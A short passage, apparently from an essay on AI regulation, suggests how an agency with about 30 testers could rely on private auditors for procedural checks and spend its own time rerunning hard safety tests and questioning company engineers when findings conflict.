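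An agency with 30 good testers could let private auditors confirm that employees had completed their training, that reports went out on time and that the company ran the tests it had promised. Its testers could then spend their time repeating a sample of the hardest tests and questioning the company's engineers about the results. They would also have to decide what to do when an auditor, an evaluator and the company all agreed that a model was safe but their own test suggested otherwise.
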